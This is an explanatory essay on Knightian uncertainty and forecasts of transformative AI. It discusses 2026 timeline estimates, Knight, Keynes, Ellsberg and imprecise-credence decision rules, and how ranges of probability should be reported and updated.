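# Knightian Uncertainty and the Future of AI: Can the Path to Transformative AI Be Predicted?

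## What is being predicted, and what Knight meant by uncertainty

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a well-founded probability. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished risks that people can measure, such as the chance that a house will burn down, from uncertainty about the future that they cannot measure. Economists and philosophers have argued about the distinction ever since. It matters for artificial intelligence because governments, companies and families are making plans that depend on how capable AI will become and how soon, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can assign probabilities to those outcomes.

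Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ widely in late 2026. On November 10 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, debated the researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. The host summarises their main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress driven by AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. His median year for full automation, a different and probably harder milestone, is 2040, meaning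 he thinks it as likely to come after 2040 as before.

Other people reject such forecasts. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, in a video clip, calls the claim that AI will probably be smarter than us by 2030 "completely baseless". Häggström (2026) quotes her in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* in order to disagree. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number for the probability that AI kills everyone. His complaint is about the odds of catastrophe rather than arrival dates, but the same suspicion applies to both. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, thinks the more basic problem is that people share no standard for what would entitle anyone to make a claim about the future.

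### What the forecasts are about

Some of this disagreement is shallower than it looks, because forecasters are often predicting dates for different events. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people do, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect with 35–65% probability before 2028 falls between the two, since AI must outperform the top experts but need not do so by a wide margin. They also use an earlier milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly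 the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI and employ the best human researchers in the world.

All of these describe what a system can do, whereas *transformative AI* means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system might pass every laboratory test of AGI but transform nothing for years if cost, law or habit kept it out of use. AI with obvious gaps in its abilities could still be transformative if it took over enough of scientific research.

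A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A *trajectory* is the whole course of AI progress and its effects, including the order in which abilities appear and what people do with them. Someone could get the timeline right and still be very wrong about the trajectory. Two views of the trajectory dominate the debate. In a *singularity scenario*, AI that improves AI makes progress accelerate far beyond historical rates. In *business as usual*, growth, work and institutions continue on roughly their recent course, with AI as one more technology.

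Whether a piece of evidence matters can depend on which milestone is being predicted. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that progress at the AI company Anthropic had sped up, largely thanks to AI. Tadepalli had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects to the inference. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines, he says, mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because they expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow it down. METR's report therefore gives them no reason to stop doubting that step.

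Survey forecasts vary with how a milestone is defined. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked a large sample of AI researchers when various milestones would arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labour". They attribute the 69-year gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both milestones, and a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Some of the gap must come from people responding differently to the words "tasks" and "occupations".

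The medians are also unstable. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Rewording a question while keeping the definition fixed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. (Progress since then has outrun most forecasts, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found for the past 18 months.) It would therefore be a mistake to quote 2047 as AI researchers' view of when powerful AI will arrive without saying which question produced it.

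But better definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If these people agree on the terms and the facts and still differ by decades, the question is what would make any of their probabilities correct, which Knight answered for business decisions.

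### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight was trying to explain profit. In the theory of perfect competition, prices fall until they just cover costs, so profit should disappear. One familiar explanation was that profit rewards the businessman for taking risks. Knight thought this confused two kinds of risk, and he borrowed an example from champagne-making to show the difference. Some bottles always burst, but the proportion is nearly constant in any producer's business, so the producer treats the breakage as an expense and adds it to the price. A homeowner with only one house cannot do this with fire, but an insurer with thousands of policies can. Once people know the odds and can pool enough cases, the hazard becomes a fixed cost. A measurable uncertainty, as Knight puts it, "is not in effect an uncertainty at all", and so it cannot be the source of profit. He called the measurable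 kind *risk* and kept *uncertainty* for the rest.

Behind this lies a classification of probabilities by how people arrive at them. Knight distinguishes three types.

*A priori probability* comes from calculation. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die is one in six, and it would be ridiculous to throw the die several hundred thousand times to find that out. The throws are identical except for truly indeterminate factors.

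*Statistical probability* comes from counting. No one can deduce from first principles what share of a city's buildings will burn next year, so insurers look at what share burned in the past. Because the buildings are never quite alike, insurers sort them into finer classes and adjust the rate for a particular building where they have reason to, which already involves some judgment.

*Estimates* are the remaining case, in which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. He calculates as well as he can, but the outcome depends on so many things particular to his firm and the moment that there are no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. He has to form an opinion, and he also judges how good that opinion is. How boldly he acts depends as much on the second judgment as on the first.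 He can express either as a fraction, say three chances in four. Knight thinks the confusion arises because this fraction looks exactly like the insurer's, and he considers it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability that the judgment is correct.

An urn of red and black balls illustrates the difference. A person who has counted the balls knows the probability of drawing a red one. A person who has looked into the urn but not counted can estimate that probability. A third person, who knows only that the urn contains both colours, would have to treat the chances as equal if forced to bet.

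People who invoke Knight against AI forecasts tend to leave out how much he qualified his distinction between statistics and estimates. He saw "all gradations" between the two, because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone can form a class of cases by accepting a loose enough similarity. One could ask what proportion of factory extensions succeed, though Knight doubted that a manufacturer would act on the answer. For AI, one could ask how long earlier technologies took to spread, and the same doubt applies. He thought it more promising to classify predictions by the person making them. If somebody has made many predictions of a certain sort, others can count how often they came true and so learn how much to trust a new one. Forecasters now use the term *calibration* for the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen.

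Knight also conceded that someone facing a one-off decision will act the same way whether the odds are measured or merely estimated, because a person acts on the odds as they appear. He added that sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, since gains and losses even out over a lifetime of decisions. He made an exception for a decision that stakes one's entire fortune or one's life. The arrival of superintelligence, if it comes, is about as close to that exception as anything could be. Knight therefore offers no simple justification for ignoring a probability because it is only an estimate.

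### Keynes, and the events nobody has listed

John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction, and his examples are closer to the AI question than a factory is. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and even the weather is only moderately so. He applies the term to the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in the social system of 1970. He writes that there is no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatever" on these matters.

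Two of those examples, the fate of an invention and the shape of society 33 years later, are almost exactly what AI forecasters now try to estimate. Still, Keynes's conclusion is stronger than his examples support, because people can know a fair amount about an event without being able to calculate its probability. In 1937, a well-informed person could not calculate the probability of a European war, but could reasonably think it more likely within five years than within one, or more likely to start over Czechoslovakia than over Portugal.

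People still have to act under uncertainty, and Keynes described how they do it. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience would justify. They trust that current prices correctly reflect future prospects. And because they doubt their own judgment, they follow what everyone else seems to think. The first habit is close to assuming business as usual. Keynes warned that expectations formed this way are liable to sudden and violent change because they have so little basis. The rapid revisions of AI timelines in 2026 might be an example, but they might equally be reasonable responses to a lot of new evidence, and their speed alone doesn't show which.

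In Knight's example of the manufacturer and Keynes's example of a war, we can say what the possible outcomes are. The factory, for instance, will either make a profit or not. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, were concerned with a worse predicament, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes as one where not all of the relevant events can even be conceived. Carpenter and colleagues think the harms of advanced AI are like this, unlike the side effects of drugs. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, many of the possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them. A probability distribution divides 100% among separate outcomes, and an analyst cannot divide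 it among outcomes that no one has described.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore place AI beyond Knightian uncertainty, which they take to cover only events that people can list. That is a fair reading of most of Knight's book, but he did recognize that some events can't be listed in advance. He gives them only one sentence, at the end of a list of the things that make business uncertain, where he mentions occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

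### Three grades of uncertainty

Combining these authors' distinctions gives three grades of uncertainty. With *risk*, people know the probabilities or can measure them from repeated cases. With *ambiguity*, people can list the possible outcomes, but the evidence doesn't support a single probability for each. With *unawareness*, the list is incomplete because nobody has thought of some of the outcomes that matter. Policy analysts use a looser term, *deep uncertainty*, for cases where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. It can include both ambiguity and unawareness.

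Questions about AI fall into all three grades, which is one reason why the bare statement that "AI is unpredictable" is hard to assess.

How much computing power AI companies will have in use in two years is close to a question of risk in Knight's sense. The main reason, given by Sarma and colleagues, is that trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware and from large investments by people with money at stake. Companies order chips well ahead and data centres take time to build, so much of the computing power for late 2028 is already under contract or construction. Forecasters can also draw on a long series of past years. The question still isn't purely one of risk, because a blockade of Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips come from, or a collapse in investment would break the trend, and there is no table of past cases that gives the frequency of either. A forecaster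 is roughly in the position of Knight's fire insurer, who starts from the figures and then adjusts them by judgment.

The year in which AGI arrives is a matter of ambiguity. We can list the possible outcomes (2027, 2028 and so on, or never), but AGI has not arrived before, so there is no frequency to count, and any probability depends on what one chooses to compare AGI with. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, while the big survey gave 2047. They also point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. One of these methods may be much better than the others, but nobody can currently show which in a way that would satisfy an insurer.

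Predicting what courts, property and government will look like after superintelligence is mostly a problem of unawareness. People can name some possibilities, such as a world state or rule by whichever company develops superintelligence first, but they will miss those that depend on inventions and bargains no one has made yet. Carpenter and colleagues open with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the automobile. Institutions are like the traffic jam in that they are consequences of inventions. An analyst can assign, say, 60% to "something else", but can say very little about what that includes or how to prepare for it.

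The grade of uncertainty depends on the question as much as on the subject. "Will the United States Congress still pass laws in 2060?" has two possible answers, so the list is complete whatever has happened to AI by then. There is still unawareness about the reasons for either answer, since a forecaster has to allow for causes that nobody has thought of. That makes the forecaster's probability less trustworthy, but because the list of answers is complete, the forecaster can still state a probability and have it scored later.

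Some questions are hard to classify as either risk or uncertainty, such as how fast AI will be progressing a few months from now. The horizon is short, the quantity is a number, and the AI Futures Project had a mathematical model of it, all of which suggests risk. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. But less than three months earlier they had published forecasts from their model, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, put less than a 4% chance on a speed-up that large by November.

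If that 4% was like the chance of a bursting bottle, the forecasters were unlucky, as anyone will be once in 25 times. If the model was wrong, the 4% did not measure anything. Analysts cannot tell bad luck from a bad model after a single miss, and when Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause, they reached no strong conclusion. The outcome is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. So the question falls under ambiguity, but only narrowly. After a few dozen forecasts of this kind, each with a recorded result, analysts would know how far to trust the model, and the question would move towards risk, as Knight described. That assumes the pace of progress does not change so much that early results are no longer a guide to later ones.

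### A wide distribution, or none

"Nobody knows when AGI will come" can mean either that the probability distribution over arrival dates is very wide or that no distribution is justified.

The spread of a probability distribution is independent of whether the uncertainty is Knightian. A fair wheel with a hundred slots, numbered 2027 to 2126, gives each year a 1% chance. That distribution is very wide, but the wheel involves only risk, because the probabilities are known. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018) introduces the subject with two urns of black and white balls. You have counted the balls in the first urn and found equal numbers of each colour, but you know nothing about the proportion in the second. A draw from either urn has only two possible outcomes, and many people would give each a probability of one half. They would base this on the count for the first urn, and on having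 no reason to favour either colour for the second. Keynes thought the probability was the same for both urns but the *weight* of the evidence behind it differed.

Hill explains that a set of probabilities can express the lack of evidence better than a single one, for instance every value from 0.3 to 0.7 for drawing black from the uncounted urn. A degree of belief expressed as one probability is a *credence*, and a belief represented by a set of probabilities is an *imprecise credence*. Suppose one forecaster puts 10% on AGI before 2028, 50% before 2040 and 90% before 2100. This forecast sounds modest, but it implies a chance of exactly 40% for the years from 2028 to 2039, and the rules of probability dictate how the forecaster should revise it when news arrives. A second forecaster says that the chance of AGI before 2030 is somewhere from 10% to 70% and that the evidence will not narrow it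 further. Recording the midpoint, 40%, as this forecaster's best guess would be a misrepresentation, because the forecaster meant that no value in the range has a better claim than the others.

It is often unclear which sort of statement a real forecast is. The 35–65% from Lifland and colleagues could be the range of several people's definite probabilities, or it could be the imprecise credence of a group. Averaging forecasts makes this even less clear. If Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%" means 60%, averaging it with Erdil's 20% gives 40%, which neither man believes. Some would say that 40% is the right probability for an onlooker who trusts them equally. Others would say that it presents a disagreement about the evidence as a fact about the world.

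Whether the course of AI can be predicted depends far more on whether a justified probability distribution exists than on whether the favoured year is 2027 or 2047. If one exists and is merely wide, forecasters can argue about its shape, narrow it as data come in, and give it to planners who weigh outcomes by their probability. If none exists, the forecasters' percentages are estimates in Knight's sense, planners need a way of choosing that does not depend on them, and an average of fifty such estimates may be no better founded than one.

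## Whether a probability can always be given

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences, and revise them by fixed rules as evidence comes in. They think anyone can express any uncertainty as a credence, however thin the evidence. They claim that a person who refuses to settle on one will make worse decisions, even if the credence doesn't measure a frequency or anything else in the world. The question of whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 is a good test of this view, since any answer would be an estimate in Knight's sense.

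### Credences as betting rates

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to willingness to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the resulting definition, in which your credence in a claim is the number α at which you are indifferent between a bet that wins 1 − α if the claim is true and loses α if it is false, and the reverse bet. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2035. If you are equally willing to buy or sell it for $30, your credence that transformative AI will arrive by then is 30%.

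Credences also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose you would pay $60 for that ticket and also $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI does *not* arrive by 2035. A bookmaker who sells you both collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*, and people can avoid one only if their credences obey the laws of probability. This requirement is weak, because it allows someone to be 30% confident that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and 70% confident that it won't, or the reverse.

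The statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of prices. His 1954 theory requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two acts a person either prefers one or is indifferent. It also includes the *sure-thing principle*, which is that a preference between two acts should not depend on what happens in circumstances where both give the same result. Savage proved that people who meet all his conditions choose as if they had one probability for each event and one scale of value, or *utility*, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On this theory, a student who chooses a ten-year training over a two-year one reveals something about her credence in transformative AI by 2035, even if she says that nobody can know.

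Actual bets are a poor way to measure this credence. After a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, $100 might be worth very little to the winner, so someone who thinks the ticket will probably pay out might still pay only $10 for it. The seller may also know more than the buyer. If I toss a coin and look at it, you can be 50% confident of heads and still be foolish to bet against me. Similarly, someone selling tickets on AI may work at an AI company.

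Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, answers this in a series of essays that includes *Knightian uncertainty*. He says we can turn down a bookmaker's bets, but the bets that matter to a Bayesian come from nature, and we can't decline those because doing nothing is also a choice. In his view, every decision is therefore a bet on which available action will turn out best.

Soares also thinks that ordinary probability theory can handle events nobody has thought of. In his example, your credence that there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years is 50%, but you expect some development that would astonish you today. You can ask whether such surprises would, on the whole, make a cure easier or harder, and adjust your credence accordingly. If you have no reason to expect either, you leave it at 50% but expect it to change a great deal over the years. Soares sees this as how a limited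 mind applies probability theory, and he takes the same view of imprecise estimates. He would happily date a Tyrannosaurus skeleton to within a million years but would feel uncomfortable naming the millennium. If something important depended on the millennium, he would give his best guess.

To apply this to the 2035 question, a forecaster must judge whether the surprises would, on balance, raise or lower the probability. The forecaster has not thought of these surprises, so it is hard to see what could make one such judgment better than another, except a record of how earlier surprises turned out.

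### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg posed the best-known challenge to Savage. In his example, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet wins on | Winning balls | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
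| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet with the known chance. No set of credences fits both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference implies that *r* > *b*, while the second implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore that *b* > *r*. These choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with the same payment on yellow added to both.

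Ellsberg (1961) wrote in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that these people's behaviour was deliberate and orderly and followed a rule. He did not think they were confused. They acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, though they did not actually expect the worst.

Experimenters have found the pattern many times, but it is far from universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments suggest that it is rarer than people usually think. Suspicion that the urn is rigged could also explain the pattern. If the person offering the bet also filled the urn, it would be sensible to expect few blue balls when the prize is on blue and few yellow balls when it is on yellow. A Bayesian who expected this would make the same choices.

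Another argument holds that avoiding the unknown colours is pointless. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you bet on blue or on yellow. If the urn holds *n* blue balls, your chance of winning is ½ × *n*/90 + ½ × (60 − *n*)/90, which is exactly 1/3 whatever *n* is, the same as for red. This is a strong argument against paying extra for red, but it works only if someone offers both colours at the same stakes. A student choosing a career can't bet for or against transformative AI at equal stakes.

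In any case, a choice can be common without being reasonable. A better argument for Ellsberg's choosers is Keynes's point about the weight of evidence, that a single probability doesn't show how little evidence lies behind it. Bayesians reply that the weight of evidence affects how far a credence moves when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Before any tosses, their credence in heads is 50%, and a single head raises it to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses it is again 50%, but another head raises it only to 50.5%. The Bayesian's beliefs therefore do reflect the difference in evidence. As Hill points out, though, the Bayesian still values a single bet on the next toss the same after those 100 tosses as before any.

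The other problem is that ignorance does not determine a probability. Suppose that at the end of 2026 all you know is that the remaining work towards transformative AI will take between 3 and 27 years at a steady pace. If you treat every length of time as equally likely, the chance that the work is done within nine years, by the end of 2035, is 6/24, or 25%. But you could also treat every *pace* as equally likely, from 1/27 to 1/3 of the work per year. Finishing within nine years requires a pace of at least 1/9, which then has a 75% chance. The two descriptions contain the same information, but treating the possibilities as equally likely gives a different probability for each. A Bayesian needs some other reason to choose between them, and may not have one.

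### Belief as a set of probabilities

An imprecise credence is meant for this situation. Formally, a belief state is a set *P* of probability functions. Each function *p* in the set assigns every claim a number from 0 to 1, assigns 1 to what is certain, and assigns "A or B" the sum of its numbers for A and B when they can't both be true. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value any function in the set assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest (strictly, the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since the values may approach a limit without reaching it). When evidence E arrives, we revise each function separately by the usual rule, *p*(X given E) = *p*(X and E) / *p*(E).

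People often picture the set as a committee whose members each have definite opinions. The interval from the lowest probability to the highest only summarizes those opinions. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each get an interval from 0 to 2/3, but every member agrees that the two probabilities add up to exactly 2/3. You couldn't work that out from the two intervals alone.

Someone with such a set can reject Savage's demand for complete preferences. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two things from being undecided. If you are indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option makes you prefer it. But if you can't decide between $40 and a ticket that pays out if transformative AI arrives by 2035, you may well still be undecided when the offer rises to $41.

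The best-known rule for acting on a set of probability functions is *maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989. For each available act, a person finds the lowest expected utility under any function in the set, then chooses the act for which this figure is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on blue, while it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". A person following the rule therefore bets on red in the first case and "blue or yellow" in the second, as many people do.

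Soares tests the rule on a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere from 40% to 60%. You can pay $0.50 to bet on heads or on tails, and a correct guess pays $1.10. Betting on heads has an expected value of 1.10*h* − 0.50, where *h* is the chance of heads, which is −6 cents at 40% and +16 cents at 60%. Betting on tails has an expected value of +16 cents at 40% and −6 cents at 60%. Under the maxmin rule, you refuse either bet if it is offered alone, because its lowest expected value, −6 cents, is worse than the zero from doing nothing. If both are offered together, you accept the pair, because it costs $1.00 and pays $1.10 for certain.

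No single credence could produce this behaviour. The expected values of the two bets always add up to 10 cents, so at least one is worth 5 cents or more, and a Bayesian would take that one.

Other rules are less pessimistic. The *Hurwicz criterion* takes a weighted average of the worst and best figures, with weight α on the worst. Someone who follows it refuses Soares's single bets only when α is above about 0.73. A *unanimity rule* ranks one act above another only if the act does better under every function in the set, and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

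Under maxmin, an agent may even pay to remain ignorant. Suppose a second coin, known to be fair, will decide which of Soares's two bets the agent gets, and the agent must accept or refuse before that coin lands. The agent's chance of guessing right is exactly 50%, whatever the bias of the first coin, so the bet is worth 5 cents and the agent accepts. But if the agent sees the second coin before deciding, it knows which bet it faces and refuses, so it gains nothing. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to look. A Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind. A Bayesian who thought the first coin had a 60% chance of heads would take the bet on heads and refuse the bet on tails, so looking would raise the expected value from 5 cents to 8.

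Soares also argues that maxmin, which people like because it seems cautious, is cautious only about the uncertainty that went into the set. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and choose a drawer. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the other. In the worse box, drawer A holds a gamble with a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of a prize large enough (more than $99,200) to raise the gamble's expected value above $2. The maxmin agent assumes it has the worse box and takes the gamble. Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. A person who would be ruined by a loss should count it as very bad, and will then avoid it under the ordinary Bayesian rule.

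He also imagines a tennis match that has already finished. You might say that your credence that a given player won should be either 0% or 100%, though you don't know which. If both values go into the set, then under the maxmin rule you would refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one. A defender could answer that nobody should put 0% and 100% into the set just because the match is over. That seems right, but it means that the rule gives sensible answers only if the set is sensible.

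### Whether credences should be sharp

The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, even a perfectly rational thinker with unlimited computing power would decline to settle on a single probability, because imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a rational person must always have an exact credence. Elga admits that this can seem wrong. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Neither 54% nor 18% looks like the right credence that toothpaste comes next. Elga's argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. You know you will get both offers, one right after the other, and will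 learn nothing in between.

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is plainly a mistake. No one with a sharp credence would refuse both, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. But someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80% may refuse both if the range makes each bet optional. A rule that uses the midpoint avoids this, but it fixes the price of a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, so the person bets just as they would with a sharp credence of 45%. Elga also considers rules that tie the second choice to the first. He objects that a person who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from Bet B whether or not Bet A came before it, so the earlier refusal should make no difference.

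Elga argues that a rational person must have a definite credence, but he does not claim that everybody with the same evidence must have the same one. On his view, Kokotajlo and Erdil could both be rational with very different credences about AI.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not rule out the maxmin rule. A maxmin agent who looks ahead sees that if it accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B and gain a sure $5, whereas if it refuses Bet A, it will refuse Bet B too and end with nothing. So it accepts both. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule along these lines in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga's remaining objection is that maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

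Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires of a series of choices. One can also doubt that a problem with decision rules counts against a description of belief. If the evidence does not single out a number between 10% and 80%, the lack of a tidy betting rule doesn't change that. People who use ranges must accept odd behaviour in some sequences of choices, while people who use sharp credences must pick a number that their evidence does not support.

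### Ranges that widen, and where their edges come from

Evidence can make a credence less precise, which philosophers call *dilation*. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim X about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands showing "X", it has landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in X, which runs from 0% to 100%. The range is just as wide if the coin shows "not X". White finds it absurd that you could know before looking at the coin that looking will replace your precise credence with this range.

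Dilation looks less absurd in a forecasting case. Suppose that your set contains two probability functions, and both give a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028. In the first, transformative AI by 2035 has a 60% chance if the automation happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. In the second, the chances are 40% and 30%. Both functions therefore give transformative AI by 2035 a 35% chance overall. Your credence will spread to 40–60% if the automation happens and to 10–30% if it doesn't, because the functions disagree about how much the automation matters. But the example also shows that a narrow range doesn't always reflect good evidence, which weakens one of the main reasons for using ranges.

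The edges of the set are a more serious problem. No evidence can narrow a set that starts with every value from 0% to 100%, however modest that starting point might seem. This difficulty is known as *belief inertia*. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. However large that factor is, a starting value close enough to zero will still end up close to zero.

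Leaving out the extremes helps, but the result depends on where the cutoff is set. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2035 than if it isn't. That evidence raises the lower end of a range from 1% to about 9%, or from 0.1% to about 1%. It gives no reason to prefer either starting point, so the choice of lower end is arbitrary in the same way that made people reject a single number.

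Hill describes a related difficulty with the maxmin rule. If one person's set of probabilities lies inside another's, the person with the smaller set behaves as though less averse to uncertainty. An observer who sees someone act on a range of 40–60% instead of 0–100% can't tell whether that person has more information or more tolerance for uncertainty. This matters for a forecast because readers want to know what the forecaster believes, and their own tolerance for uncertainty may be quite different.

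Ranges are also hard to score. A common rule for single probabilities penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty under this rule by reporting what they believe. For example, someone who thinks an event is 40% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 40% and 0.25 for reporting 30%. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem to argue that no rule for imprecise credences makes honest reporting strictly best. That is a real drawback in a field that badly needs to find out whose forecasts to trust.

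### Allowing for a broken model

The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a position between the two camps in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). He distinguishes "inside view norms", under which people report what their model of the world implies, from "Knightian norms", under which they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Two people with the same model might therefore report 90% and 50%, and argue about a difference that comes from their norms rather than their views on AI.

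Ngo gives the example of someone 200 years ago wondering whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could consider every science they know or can imagine and still never think of computer science. Other questions turn out to be badly posed, such as how much phlogiston weighs.

Ngo proposes estimating Knightian uncertainty, which sounds contradictory because that uncertainty is called unquantifiable. He argues that you can judge how likely a model is to fail from the type of evidence behind it, though not from its content. He would look at how long you have thought about the subject and how many successful predictions you have made. Knight's manufacturer did something similar when he judged the quality of his own opinion. Ngo suggests reporting the result in three parts, as X% true, Y% false and Z% Knightian uncertainty.

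Some readers of Ngo's essay replied that this is just a grander name for ordinary model error, since he puts a number on it like any other uncertainty. Another pointed out that doubting a model changes your forecast only if you would forecast something different without it. Suppose your model gives 50% for transformative AI by 2035, and you think there is a 30% chance that the model is broken. If you would say 20% without the model, your overall credence is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. If you would say 50% without it, your overall credence stays at 50%.

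Both replies are correct if you divide up the Z%. If you don't, the report is an imprecise credence. With 35% true, 35% false and 30% Knightian, the chance of transformative AI by 2035 could be anything from 35% to 65%. Ngo's format is useful in practice because it shows how much of a forecast depends on the model, though it doesn't settle the dispute between Bayesians and their critics.

### Transformative AI by 2035

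A hypothetical ticket pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2035, and we assume for simplicity that money keeps its value. A Bayesian with a credence of 40% buys the ticket below $40 and sells it above that price. A maxmin agent with a range of 20–60% buys below $20, sells above $60 and does neither in between. A forecaster who follows Ngo and divides up the uncertainty as above trades at $41, and one who leaves it undivided neither buys nor sells between $35 and $65.

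All of them buy if the price is $10 and sell if it is $80. Their theories of belief matter only when the price falls inside someone's range. The same is true of other decisions. If a precaution is worth taking at a 5% chance, it is worth taking on all of these views.

A forecaster who gives a range should also update on evidence, much as a Bayesian does. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. A Bayesian who started at 40% would move to 67%, and a forecaster who started with a range of 20–60% would move to roughly 43–82%.

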